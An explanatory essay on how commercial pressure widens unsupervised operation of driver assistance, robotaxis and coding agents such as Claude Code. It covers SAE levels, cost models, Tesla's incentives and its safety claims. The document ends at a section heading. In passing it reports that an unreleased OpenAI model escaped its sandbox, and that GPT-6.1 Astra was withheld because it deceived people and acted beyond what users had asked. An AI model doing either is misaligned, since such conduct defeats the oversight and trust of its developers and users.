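# Commercial pressure and the widening of unsupervised operation in driver assistance, robotaxis and coding agents

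## What limits unsupervised operation, and how the limits widen

Driver-assistance systems, robotaxis and coding agents all use learned software to do work that a person would otherwise do. A driver-assistance system steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road. A robotaxi is a taxi without a driver. A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that edits files, runs commands and completes programming tasks with some independence. Each has limits on what it may do without a person checking, such as which roads it may drive on, at what speed, which commands it may run, or how long it may operate. Companies have been loosening these limits, partly because a system that needs no watcher costs less to run, and regulators have had to choose whether to step in before or after each change.

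The supervisor is the person who is supposed to notice and correct a failure in time. This is the driver in a car with driver assistance, a safety operator in a robotaxi on trial, and the developer who approves commands for a coding agent. The operating envelope is the conditions in which a system may act, the actions it may take, and how long it may act. A widening is any change that enlarges the envelope, including the removal of a supervisor, and a narrowing is any change that shrinks it.

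### The operational design domain and the SAE levels

Most of the vocabulary for cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016 from the engineering association SAE International. Its central term is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which a manufacturer designed a driving system, such as road type, place, weather, time of day and traffic. The system works as designed only when all of these conditions hold. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle for use only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

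The manufacturer sets the operational design domain (ODD), usually according to what the technology can handle, but a footnote in J3016 also allows for business reasons such as revenue potential and risk management. The edge of a robotaxi's service area is therefore poor evidence of where the car would begin to fail.

J3016 also sorts driving systems into six levels. Most of the levels differ in who must notice a failure. They also differ in who performs the fallback, which is the response that brings the car to a safe state when the system fails or leaves its ODD.

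| Level | What the system does | Who must notice a failure | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained part of the driving | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | All the driving, inside its ODD | The system, which alerts the person; the person must also react to obvious faults such as a burst tyre | Usually the person |
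| 4 | All the driving, inside its ODD | The system | The system |
| 5 | All the driving, wherever a typically skilled person could drive | The system | The system |

Driver assistance here means Level 2. The system can hold the lane and the distance to the car ahead, but it cannot recognise some objects and events, so the driver has to watch for them. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must take over when prompted, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. At Level 4 nobody has to respond. The car might pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and call for help while its passenger sleeps. A remote worker may still advise a Level 4 car that is stuck, for instance by identifying an object in its lane as an empty bag, but the system still does the driving.

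The manufacturer assigns the level based on what the designers intend, and SAE International accepts that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A prototype intended for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene. A company can therefore remove the test driver, the largest single change in who catches an error, without changing the car's level. This makes the levels a poor way to track how an envelope grows, which is one reason to keep the broader term.

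Coding agents have no equally recognized standard. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed five levels based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In practice, an agent's settings define its limits. According to *Permission modes*, part of the manual for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the user picks a mode as a baseline, then adds rules that approve particular tools in advance or block them. Blocking rules apply in every mode, even the one that skips most permission checks.

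### Five ways an envelope widens

New conditions are the easiest kind of widening to see, because for cars they show up on a map. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, began opening its driverless service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). For a coding agent, the closest equivalent to a new street is a new folder. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Martin Emde, whose work across several code repositories used to stall whenever the agent needed approval to enter another folder, but now runs without stopping.

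Higher speed leaves less time to correct a mistake, even within the same operating area. In 2025, Mercedes-Benz raised the top speed of Drive Pilot, its Level 3 motorway system, from 60 to 95 kilometres per hour in Germany. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs about two and a half times as much distance to brake from 95 as from 60. For a coding agent, speed is the rate at which it produces work for someone to check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that auto mode, a setting in which an automated check reviews each action before it runs instead of the user, increases pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) by about 25%. That figure compares adopters with other users, and the adopters may have been more productive anyway.

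Companies also widen the limits by removing the supervisor. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin started in 2025 with an employee in each car. By August 2026 the fleet appeared to be running without one, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. Two weeks later Tesla put its running total at a million unsupervised miles, according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. Claude Code went through a similar change that same August. Its original default, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative", required the user's approval for every file write and every command. From August 14 new sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode instead. Claude Code still goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty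 in a session. Waiting for an answer is usually a low-risk fallback for a program, but not for a car in moving traffic.

A company can also run more copies of an unchanged system. Waymo plans to expand its fleet from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027, using part of $5 billion in new debt (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). No single ride becomes more dangerous, but if each car drives as much as before and fails as often per mile, the public will meet five times as many failures, and a fault in the shared software will be in five times as many cars at once. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. No carmaker could expand a fleet that fast, because cars, unlike copies of a program, have to be built in a factory.

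The remaining kind of widening is longer runs and wider permissions. J3016 distinguishes a feature that handles part of a trip, such as a traffic jam on a freeway, from one that handles the whole trip. A manufacturer that moves from the first to the second lengthens the run and nearly always adds new conditions too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The typical stretch was about 45 seconds. The length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. Customers also widen permissions themselves. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt.

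### Capability and permission

A capability gain changes what a system can do, while a widening changes what it is allowed to do or how much of it is in operation. A company can have either without the other, though news about AI often conflates them.

Limiting a capable system's autonomy is an ordinary management decision. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare it to requiring a signature from an employee who could do the job alone. At ExxonMobil, where they work, they rate an agent on two five-point scales, one for capability and one for allowed autonomy. The capability rating sets the maximum autonomy, but the level they allow also depends on how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and who would answer for it. They applied the method to a data-engineering agent already in use and gave it less autonomy than its capability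 would have permitted. Writing about agent design, Feng and colleagues similarly note that an agent with excellent test scores has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step.

Unsupervised operation widens just as often without a gain in capability. Waymo can enlarge its fleet without improving its driving system. The growth in Claude Code's longest runs is a less obvious case. Anthropic reasoned that if better models had caused it, run length should have jumped with each new release, but it rose smoothly. Growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements could all have contributed. The longest runs became somewhat shorter again after mid-January.

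Anthropic went further and inferred, on weaker evidence, a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more independence than people gave them. One comparison uses an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of a set of tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That time measures how hard the tasks are for people, in a test where mistakes have no consequences, and Anthropic itself warns against comparing it directly with how long its agent runs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it earns more when customers let its agent run. An overhang in ability may well exist, but these figures don't measure how much of it anyone could safely use.

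### Two hard cases

A driver-assistance system that works on almost every road in a country but needs a driver who watches all the time is Level 2 in J3016, however skilful it is. Many owners would call it nearly self-driving, but SAE International rules out labels such as "Level 2.5". *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide on the website NewlyPossible, gives a simple test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The system's envelope is very large, but all of it requires a watching driver, so none of it is unsupervised. Unlike Level 3 and 4 systems, which by definition block their own use outside the ODD, a Level 2 system is not required to do so, and the driver may have to keep it within its limits.

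A driverless car that serves only a few streets is Level 4, because nobody has to supervise it anywhere it operates. SAE International considers it a mistake to call such a car "fully automated", since Level 5 requires that it go wherever a typically skilled person could drive. A Level 4 system is not necessarily advanced. Driverless airport shuttles on closed tracks have met the definition for decades, and a Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

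Neither of these envelopes contains the other, so neither can be called wider. The definition of widening still applies because it compares a system with its own earlier state, not with rival products. Even so, some changes widen the envelope in one respect and narrow it in another, as when a company removes the safety operator and at the same time restricts its cars to fewer streets. A headline about "expansion" would omit the narrowing.

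### Where public authority enters

Under self-certification, a carmaker in the United States declares that its own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can sell them without an agency's approval. Once they are on sale, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests vehicles, collects complaints and crash reports, and investigates possible defects. It can order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, though manufacturers usually begin one themselves first. A software recall may involve only an over-the-air update. The federal standards developed around equipment such as brakes, lamps and airbags, so a company can often extend a driver-assistance system to new roads without certifying anything new.

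Operating permits work differently, because they govern a service as well as a vehicle. In the United States they come mainly from the states, whose requirements vary widely. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one and for deployment, and the state's Public Utilities Commission must also authorise a company to carry paying passengers. A permit can limit where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive, and a company needs the authority's approval to go beyond those limits. The authority can also suspend the permit and take the cars off the road.

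In the European Union, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer must get type approval from an authority for each type of vehicle before selling it. The authority, often relying on an outside testing body, checks a sample vehicle and its documents against common regulations, and every later car of that type has to match the sample. A software update that changes an approved function may need further approval. Type approval is a form of prior approval, which is any rule that requires a public body to agree before a company sells a system or widens its envelope.

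These arrangements mostly don't cover coding agents. Anthropic announced its change of default on August 7, 2026 and made the change a week later. It describes trials by staff, paid testers and outside firms, but doesn't mention needing a public authority's approval.

### Three views on how to widen

One view is that a company should offer its system in many conditions early, keep a human supervisor in place, and use the experience to decide when the supervisor is no longer needed. A second view, closer to what robotaxi companies do, is that a company should operate without a supervisor in a small area first and expand in steps, justifying each step with a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A third view is that a public authority should agree before each expansion, because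 the company that profits from it should not be the only judge of it.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether a person can supervise a system that seldom fails, or whether their attention drifts until they are no longer really supervising. Another is how well a good record on familiar streets or familiar code predicts performance in new conditions. A third is whether an authority can reverse a mistaken widening before many people are harmed.

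## How commercial pressure reaches the decision

Commercial pressure to widen unsupervised operation begins with the cost of paying human supervisors. Expected revenue, executives' promises to investors, executive pay and rivals' behaviour carry that pressure to the people who make the decision. It can influence them without anyone ordering an unsafe launch, mostly by making delay cost money.

### Labour cost in an invented example

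An imaginary robotaxi company spends v = $15 an hour to run each car, including energy, cleaning and insurance but not supervision. A supervisor earns w = $30 an hour and looks after N cars. Each car averages m = 12 paid miles an hour, including time spent waiting and driving empty. Each paid mile therefore costs (v + w/N)/m.

| Arrangement | Cars per supervisor (N) | Cost per paid mile | Share of the possible saving |
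|---|---|---|---|
| Safety operator in the car | 1 | $3.75 | 0% |
| Remote supervisor | 2 | $2.50 | 50% |
| Remote supervisor | 5 | $1.75 | 80% |
| Remote supervisor | 20 | about $1.38 | 95% |
| No supervisor | none | $1.25 | 100% |

A person sitting in a car can watch only that car, so one person can supervise several cars only from outside them. Going from one car per supervisor to twenty saves about $2.38 a mile, and dismissing the remote supervisor as well saves another 12.5 cents. Most of the saving therefore comes from taking the supervisor out of the car. A remote supervisor with 20 cars has three minutes an hour for each, enough to answer calls for help but not to watch the road. The company has little reason to fight a rule that requires it to keep remote supervisors, because the rule would cost it little.

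If the fare is $2 a mile, the company loses $1.75 on every paid mile with an operator aboard. It needs at least four cars per supervisor to make a profit. Until it removes the operators, each car it adds increases the loss, so expanding the fleet depends on removing them first.

The same figures can be used to estimate the cost of a delay. If the company has 1,000 cars that each run ten hours a day, keeping an operator in every car for thirty days costs about $8.6 million more than using one remote supervisor for every 20 cars. An engineer who asks for another month of testing is asking the company to spend that sum, and has to justify it by a risk that may be much harder to quantify.

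With coding agents, the customer pays the supervisor. A developer who must approve every command can supervise only one or two agents, while one who checks finished work can run several. The vendor gains indirectly because customers use the agents more, so Anthropic's estimate that output is higher in auto mode is a selling point as well as a research finding.

### Revenue and promises to investors

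Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to a Tencent News report on Tesla's results (Su, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*). More than three-quarters of new Teslas delivered in North America came with a subscription. Tesla counts owners who bought FSD outright as subscribers. They made up about 70% of the first total it published, 1.1 million at the end of 2025, according to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site.

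FSD income is still small beside car sales. *Tesla Now Has Nearly 1.5 Million FSD Subscribers* (Stumpf) reports that FSD brought in more than $65 million a month in mid-2026, when it had 1.48 million subscribers. That is under 1% of Tesla's revenue. But *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) notes that Tesla's operating margin had fallen to 1.4% in the second quarter. That works out to an operating profit of roughly $400 million. Supplying software to one more customer costs little, so even this modest income matters when profit is that thin.

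Expected income matters more. In October 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that the company would be able to make 3 million cars a year within about two years. He expected to sell them without sacrificing margins, because demand would be strong once FSD let owners text or use their phones in the car, according to a summary of the call by the software company VectorShift. That sales forecast depends on Tesla widening unsupervised operation. A year later Tesla was promising unsupervised FSD in customers' cars during 2027, according to Lambert (2026), *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

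Once executives have made such a forecast, the share price partly reflects it, and the company may plan its factories around it. A delay is then bad news that executives have to explain on the next earnings call. If a public authority controls the date, the company may pass the pressure on to that authority, as Tesla did when it urged supporters to contact the Dutch vehicle regulator.

Promises alone don't determine when a company removes supervision, though. On Tesla's October 2025 call, Musk also said he expected to have no safety drivers in large parts of Austin by the end of that year, but the fleet did not appear to be running without them until August 2026. An outsider can't tell whether Tesla delayed out of caution or because the system wasn't good enough.

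### Tesla's 2025 pay award

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved an award of up to 423,743,904 shares for Musk, with 77% of votes in favour, excluding abstentions. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, sets out the terms. The shares are divided into twelve equal parts. To earn the first, Musk must bring Tesla's market value to $2 trillion and meet any one of twelve operational goals. The second requires $2.5 trillion and two goals, and the requirements rise to $8.5 trillion and all twelve goals for the last.

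Eight of the operational goals are levels of profit. The other four are 20 million vehicles delivered, 1 million robots delivered, 10 million active FSD subscriptions and 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation. Tesla must sustain each of the last two numbers as a daily average over three months.

The award requires FSD only to provide "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions", so subscriptions to a system that still needs a watching driver appear to count. The subscription goal therefore rewards putting driver assistance into more cars. Tesla has started publishing its subscription total, which consists entirely of such subscriptions, and Electrek attributed that decision to the award. A robotaxi counts only if it offers rides without a human driver in the vehicle, so the robotaxi goal rewards removing the driver from the car, though its wording does not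 rule out remote supervisors.

Tesla has 1.74 million subscriptions, about 17% of the award's goal of 10 million. If subscriptions kept growing at 67% a year, they would reach the goal in early 2030, well within the award's ten years. But 10 million is about as many cars as Tesla has delivered in its history. The award's goal of a million robotaxis is 250 times Waymo's current fleet.

None of the twelve goals measures safety. The payment schedule does give Musk some reason for caution, because shares earned in the first five years vest only in 2033 and later ones in 2035. A disaster before then could destroy much of their value.

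Another clause covers events outside Tesla's control, including laws and enforcement policies that restrict FSD or robotaxis. If such an event substantially harms Tesla's chances of reaching one of the newer product goals, Musk can earn shares on market value alone from September 2028. This could ease the pressure, since Musk could still earn the award if a regulator refused approval. The clause also ties his pay more closely to a share price that depends partly on the promise of unsupervised driving.

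Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, defended the award in a Bloomberg interview that the company filed as a *Schedule 14A* (2025). Denholm stressed that Musk would receive nothing without meeting the goals. Denholm also said that North America has 50,000 road deaths a year, that human error causes 94% of them, and that Tesla's data show FSD is safer than a human driver. The 94% figure resembles one from a US government study, which attributed the last failure before the crash to the driver in about that share of crashes. A machine might not avoid those crashes, and it might cause new ones. Tesla's data also come mostly from cars with a person watching, whose corrections improve FSD's safety record. If Denholm is nevertheless right that FSD is safer, each month of delay leads to avoidable deaths, and commercial pressure to widen unsupervised operation benefits the public.

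The award shows what Tesla's board wants more of, but it is not evidence that Musk has approved any particular widening of unsupervised operation on weaker grounds than before.

### Competition

Competition also discourages waiting, since a company that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made this argument about AI developers. In late 2026 it proposed shared rules that would require every developer to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed limits, so each would know what its rivals had to do. The AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the plan, which leaves the exact threshold open. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a coordinated voluntary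 pause with staff earlier that autumn, but that agreement with competitors looked difficult.

Each developer might prefer that all of them wait, but still go ahead because it expects the others to go ahead. Competition can therefore push an industry past the point where any one company would have stopped on its own. Companies can also use competition as a convenient excuse. Outsiders have some reason to believe a company that blames competition if it offers to accept binding limits provided its rivals do the same, and more reason if it then supports a rule with a definite threshold.

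### Rasmussen and Vaughan on the gradual loss of safety margins

Two older theories of accidents explain how a series of reasonable decisions could end in an unsafe one. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described everyday work as moving within three boundaries. Past one the organisation goes bankrupt, past another its staff can't cope with the workload, and past the third the work is no longer safe. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy and workers save effort to avoid overload, and both pressures push the work towards the safety boundary.

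A gradual loss of safety under cost pressure is harder to notice in systems with several layers of protection, because people can weaken one layer without any visible effect. Rasmussen interpreted the Bhopal gas leak, the Zeebrugge ferry disaster and Chernobyl as results of this long drift rather than a coincidence of unrelated failures. A robotaxi company might assign more cars to each remote supervisor, then shorten its trials in each new city, and see no incidents for months after each change.

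Rasmussen's model predicts that safety margins shrink while nothing goes wrong, and shrink faster when money is tight. It also predicts that an organisation will use the extra margin from a new safeguard to work faster or more cheaply. The model would be less credible if companies kept their margins for years under heavy cost pressure without an accident or a regulator forcing them to, or if struggling companies cut margins no faster than rich ones. Its weakness is that nobody knows exactly where the safety boundary lies before crossing it, so after any accident someone can describe a series of steps that led there. A fair test has to measure the margins beforehand, for example by recording cars per supervisor or miles of testing before each launch.

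In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed seven people in January 1986 after seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had been finding damage to these seals since 1981, although the design did not allow for any. They analysed the damage, found reasons to accept it, and saw the shuttle return safely. They then judged the next case against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She argues that the managers followed their procedures and did not knowingly gamble with lives, and that pressure to launch had become part of what everyone took for granted.

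If Vaughan is right, an organisation loosens its standard for an acceptable anomaly after each one that does no harm, and its staff believe the reasons they write down for doing so. Her account would be wrong about a particular case if records showed that managers thought a risk unacceptable and went ahead anyway, or if the standard stayed fixed as anomalies accumulated. The night before Challenger's launch is awkward for this account, because engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against launching in the cold and their managers overruled them after NASA objected. Many people have seen that decision as a knowing gamble, but Vaughan attributed it to the same working habits, which demanded more proof than the engineers could give for their worry about the cold.

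In a company with plenty of money and no deadline, Vaughan's process could still operate on past success alone, but Rasmussen's would lack one of its main driving forces. Neither theory implies that every relaxation is a mistake. For example, many of the Claude Code users who let some commands run without a prompt may have learned which ones are harmless.

### What rewards caution

A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to delay unsupervised operation, but in the invented example that reason is weak. Replacing the operators with one remote supervisor per 20 cars saved about $2.38 a paid mile. If each additional serious crash cost the company $10 million, one every 4.2 million paid miles would cancel the saving. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so these cars would have to cause additional serious crashes at roughly twenty times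 that rate before claims alone made the operators worth keeping.

Losing a permit is a much bigger threat because it stops every car at once. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, lost its California permits after a crash in 2023 and never recovered. A failure can also damage a company's reputation far beyond the product that failed, and a business that uses a coding agent can switch to a rival after one serious loss of data. These threats best deter companies that have a lot to lose and expect others to trace the harm to them. A company close to bankruptcy may reasonably conclude that delay is more dangerous than any of these threats.

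Governments can add to the pressure for caution without passing a law. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6, with the government approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Two months later OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and moved resources into safety, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

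### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest recent case of a company choosing caution came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) is a Reuters story from September 28 that cites the Wall Street Journal.

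The tests concerned alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is much of what customers pay for in an agent, so a main selling point of the model was closely tied to OpenAI's reason for holding it back.

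OpenAI probably gave up less by withholding the product than it would have in a calmer year. Earlier that month, demand for its existing Astra model had strained its computing capacity so badly that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by withholding a new product. The news also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time of growing pressure on the industry over safety. And OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by November, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). Safety may still have been the deciding reason. The case refutes the claim that commercial pressure always decides the outcome, but it is weak evidence that a lab would give up a large amount of revenue for long.

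### Telling a distorted decision from a faster one

Commercial pressure distorts a decision if the company would have decided differently on the same evidence with no money at stake. But it may merely speed up a sound decision that the company would have reached later without it, because expected revenue pays for test cars and engineers, which produce evidence sooner.

A standard written and dated before the tests would help show whether commercial pressure affected the decision. If a company lowers its standard after seeing the results, and never raises it, pressure is the likely reason. Jain's phrase implies that OpenAI had a standard, but an outsider would need the earlier written version to know whether it had changed.

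Forecasts could also help show whether pressure distorts decisions or only speeds them up. Before each widening, a company could record how many crashes it expects per mile, or how many harmful commands per session. If pressure only speeds decisions up, outcomes should be worse than forecast about as often as they are better, whereas distorted decisions would repeatedly turn out worse than forecast. Results from a dozen cities might be enough to tell the difference, though a single city's would prove little.

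Launch dates are easier to get but harder to interpret. Launches may cluster just before earnings calls only because people work to deadlines. The timing is suspicious if those launches had less testing beforehand or more incidents afterwards. Refusals to launch are also relevant evidence if the company had the data to go ahead and stood to make money, as are objections from safety staff, particularly when managers overruled them without new data.

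Companies keep most of these records private. Tesla has a reason to publish its subscription count every quarter, because Musk's pay award depends on that count. The award gives Tesla no similar reason to publish the tests its system had to pass before the company widened unsupervised operation.

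## The case for widening under a human driver's supervision: driver assistance

Supporters of supervised release want a company to put driver assistance into many customers' cars early, correct faults using data from those cars, and extend the system to harder roads as its crash record improves. They compare early versions with unaided drivers, whose crashes kill roughly 40,000 people a year in the United States, and conclude that more people would die if companies waited for a near-perfect system.

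### The cost of delay

Elon Musk made this case for Tesla in a July 2016 essay, *Master Plan, Part Deux*. About three weeks earlier, Tesla had disclosed the first known death of a driver using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Musk wrote that Autopilot, used correctly, was already significantly safer than a person driving alone, so it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release" for fear of bad press or legal liability. He expected regulators worldwide to want about 6 billion miles of driving before they approved true self-driving, and customers' cars were already supplying 3 million miles a day.

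Mark Rosekind, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), told a symposium much the same that year. "We can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect," he said, according to *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* from RAND, a policy research organisation. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by RAND's Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared the lives saved by allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with the lives saved by waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all the conditions they modelled, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over the longer term, waiting never saved more lives in their model, and in some cases it led to over half a million more deaths.

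Invented numbers can illustrate where gains of this size come from. Suppose that people would cause 40,000 deaths a year, and that a new system does a tenth of all driving. If it is 10% safer than people, it saves 400 lives a year. A version that is 75% safer saves 3,000. Bringing the better version forward by one year therefore saves more lives than seven years of the early one. An early version 10% more dangerous than people would cause 400 extra deaths a year, but it would still save lives overall if each year of use brought the better version forward by seven weeks. The argument therefore depends mostly on how much faster a company learns from a large fleet. The calculation also leaves out the fact that some of the people killed in the early years would be pedestrians and other drivers, who never agreed to take part.

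RAND's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) gives a second argument for early release, which is that nobody can prove a car safe beforehand because road testing would take decades or longer. If a car causes deaths at a rate r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. At the US rate of a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its car does no worse than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

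Customers can do it much faster. By May 2026 they had driven more than 10 billion miles with FSD, Tesla's more advanced system, according to 力基咨询's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese overview of the disputes about it. But the RAND study concerned cars that drive themselves, while those 10 billion miles measure how FSD and a watching driver perform together. To estimate how FSD would perform alone, someone would have to examine when drivers took over and how often the car would otherwise have crashed. Tesla doesn't publish that information. And if drivers pay less attention as the system improves (discussed in a later section), FSD and the driver together could become more dangerous even as the software gets better.

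### From highway Autopilot to city streets

Tesla decided on every step in the table itself. Under self-certification it needed no federal approval for any of them.

| Widening | Crash evidence Tesla published at the time | What Tesla told drivers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015: Autopilot steers on highways | None | Keep your hands on the wheel; you remain responsible |
| October 2018: Autopilot guides the car between highway entrance and exit | One accident or similar event per 3.34 million miles with Autopilot, against 1.92 million without | Confirm each lane change |
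| April 2020: the car stops for traffic lights and stop signs | General Autopilot figures only | Confirm before the car passes a green light |
| October 2020: FSD Beta drives on city streets, for a few chosen customers | None for city streets | The car may "do the wrong thing at the worst time" |
| November 2022: any North American buyer can have FSD Beta | None specific to FSD until the next year | Keep your hands on the wheel and pay extra attention |
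| Spring 2024: most US owners get a free month, and Tesla adds "Supervised" to the name | An average crash rate for FSD | Supervise actively; the car is not autonomous |

Drivers used Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so the 2018 comparison is less favourable than it looks. In January 2017 NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation without seeking a recall, and reported that crashes severe enough to set off an airbag had fallen by almost 40% in Teslas after the company installed Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function. Two years later Randy Whitfield, a statistician who sued to obtain the data, found that mileage was missing for most of the cars, and that the crash rate had risen by 59% among the 5,714 with complete records. Neither percentage shows whether Autosteer was on at the time of any crash.

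Tesla sometimes restricted its driver assistance or widened access to it gradually. In January 2016, after customers posted videos of themselves misusing Autopilot, it capped Autosteer's speed on residential roads and on roads without a central divider. In 2021 it began offering FSD Beta to customers whose driving earned a high score from software in the car, starting with those with a perfect 100. By November 2022 it had dropped the score requirement. Much of FSD's record until then came from unusually careful drivers, so it was a poor guide to how ordinary buyers would use the same software.

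Tesla's advertising also worked against its warnings to drivers. In October 2016 it published a video of a car driving itself, with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads Tesla's AI work, later testified that the video portrayed what Tesla could build rather than what customers could use. A California administrative judge ruled in December 2025 that the name "Full Self-Driving" was false. According to 力基咨询, the state dropped a planned 30-day suspension of Tesla's sales licence two months later, after Tesla stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its marketing there and labelled FSD as supervised.

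Tesla has also reduced what the driver must do. In 2024 it stopped requiring regular pressure on the steering wheel as long as a camera in the cabin could see the driver watching the road. In late 2025 Musk said the newest version allowed texting in some situations, as EVMagz reported, although nearly every US state bans texting at the wheel. A footnote in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a report for investors, still reads "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous". A driver who is typing a message isn't actively supervising, so allowing texting itself widens unsupervised operation.

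### The record that is supposed to justify each step

If operation is to widen as the safety record improves, other people need to be able to check that record. Tesla advertises FSD as "7x safer" than human drivers and states in a footnote that the comparison is with an estimated US average, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla's finance chief and the chair of its board have claimed that it is as much as ten times safer.

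US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticized these figures in a June 2026 letter that draws heavily on a Reuters investigation (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They pointed out that Tesla counts its own crashes only when an airbag goes off, but compares them with national crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, a category that includes many milder ones. Tesla also compares its fairly new cars with a national fleet that is much older and has fewer safety features. It attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on within the last five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses thirty. Tesla's count therefore leaves out a crash if the driver sees trouble coming and takes control six seconds before impact. It may also miss crashes violent enough to destroy the car's data connection.

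All these choices make FSD look safer than it is. That doesn't prove FSD is more dangerous than a human driver, and the senators didn't estimate how much of the sevenfold advantage would remain after correcting for them. A fairer test would compare the same models on the same kinds of road, with FSD on and off, and count every crash within thirty seconds of its use. Tesla has the data for this, but NHTSA lacks it and can't routinely calculate a crash rate, because its reporting rule covers crashes but not the miles driven.

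The public knows even less, because Tesla asks NHTSA to withhold the details of its crash reports as confidential business information. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deadly crashes found in these records and noted how little the redacted entries reveal. Three crashes are too few to show whether a system that has driven billions of miles is safe, but without a description of what happened, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether the driver had time to intervene.

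### Super Cruise and Drive Pilot

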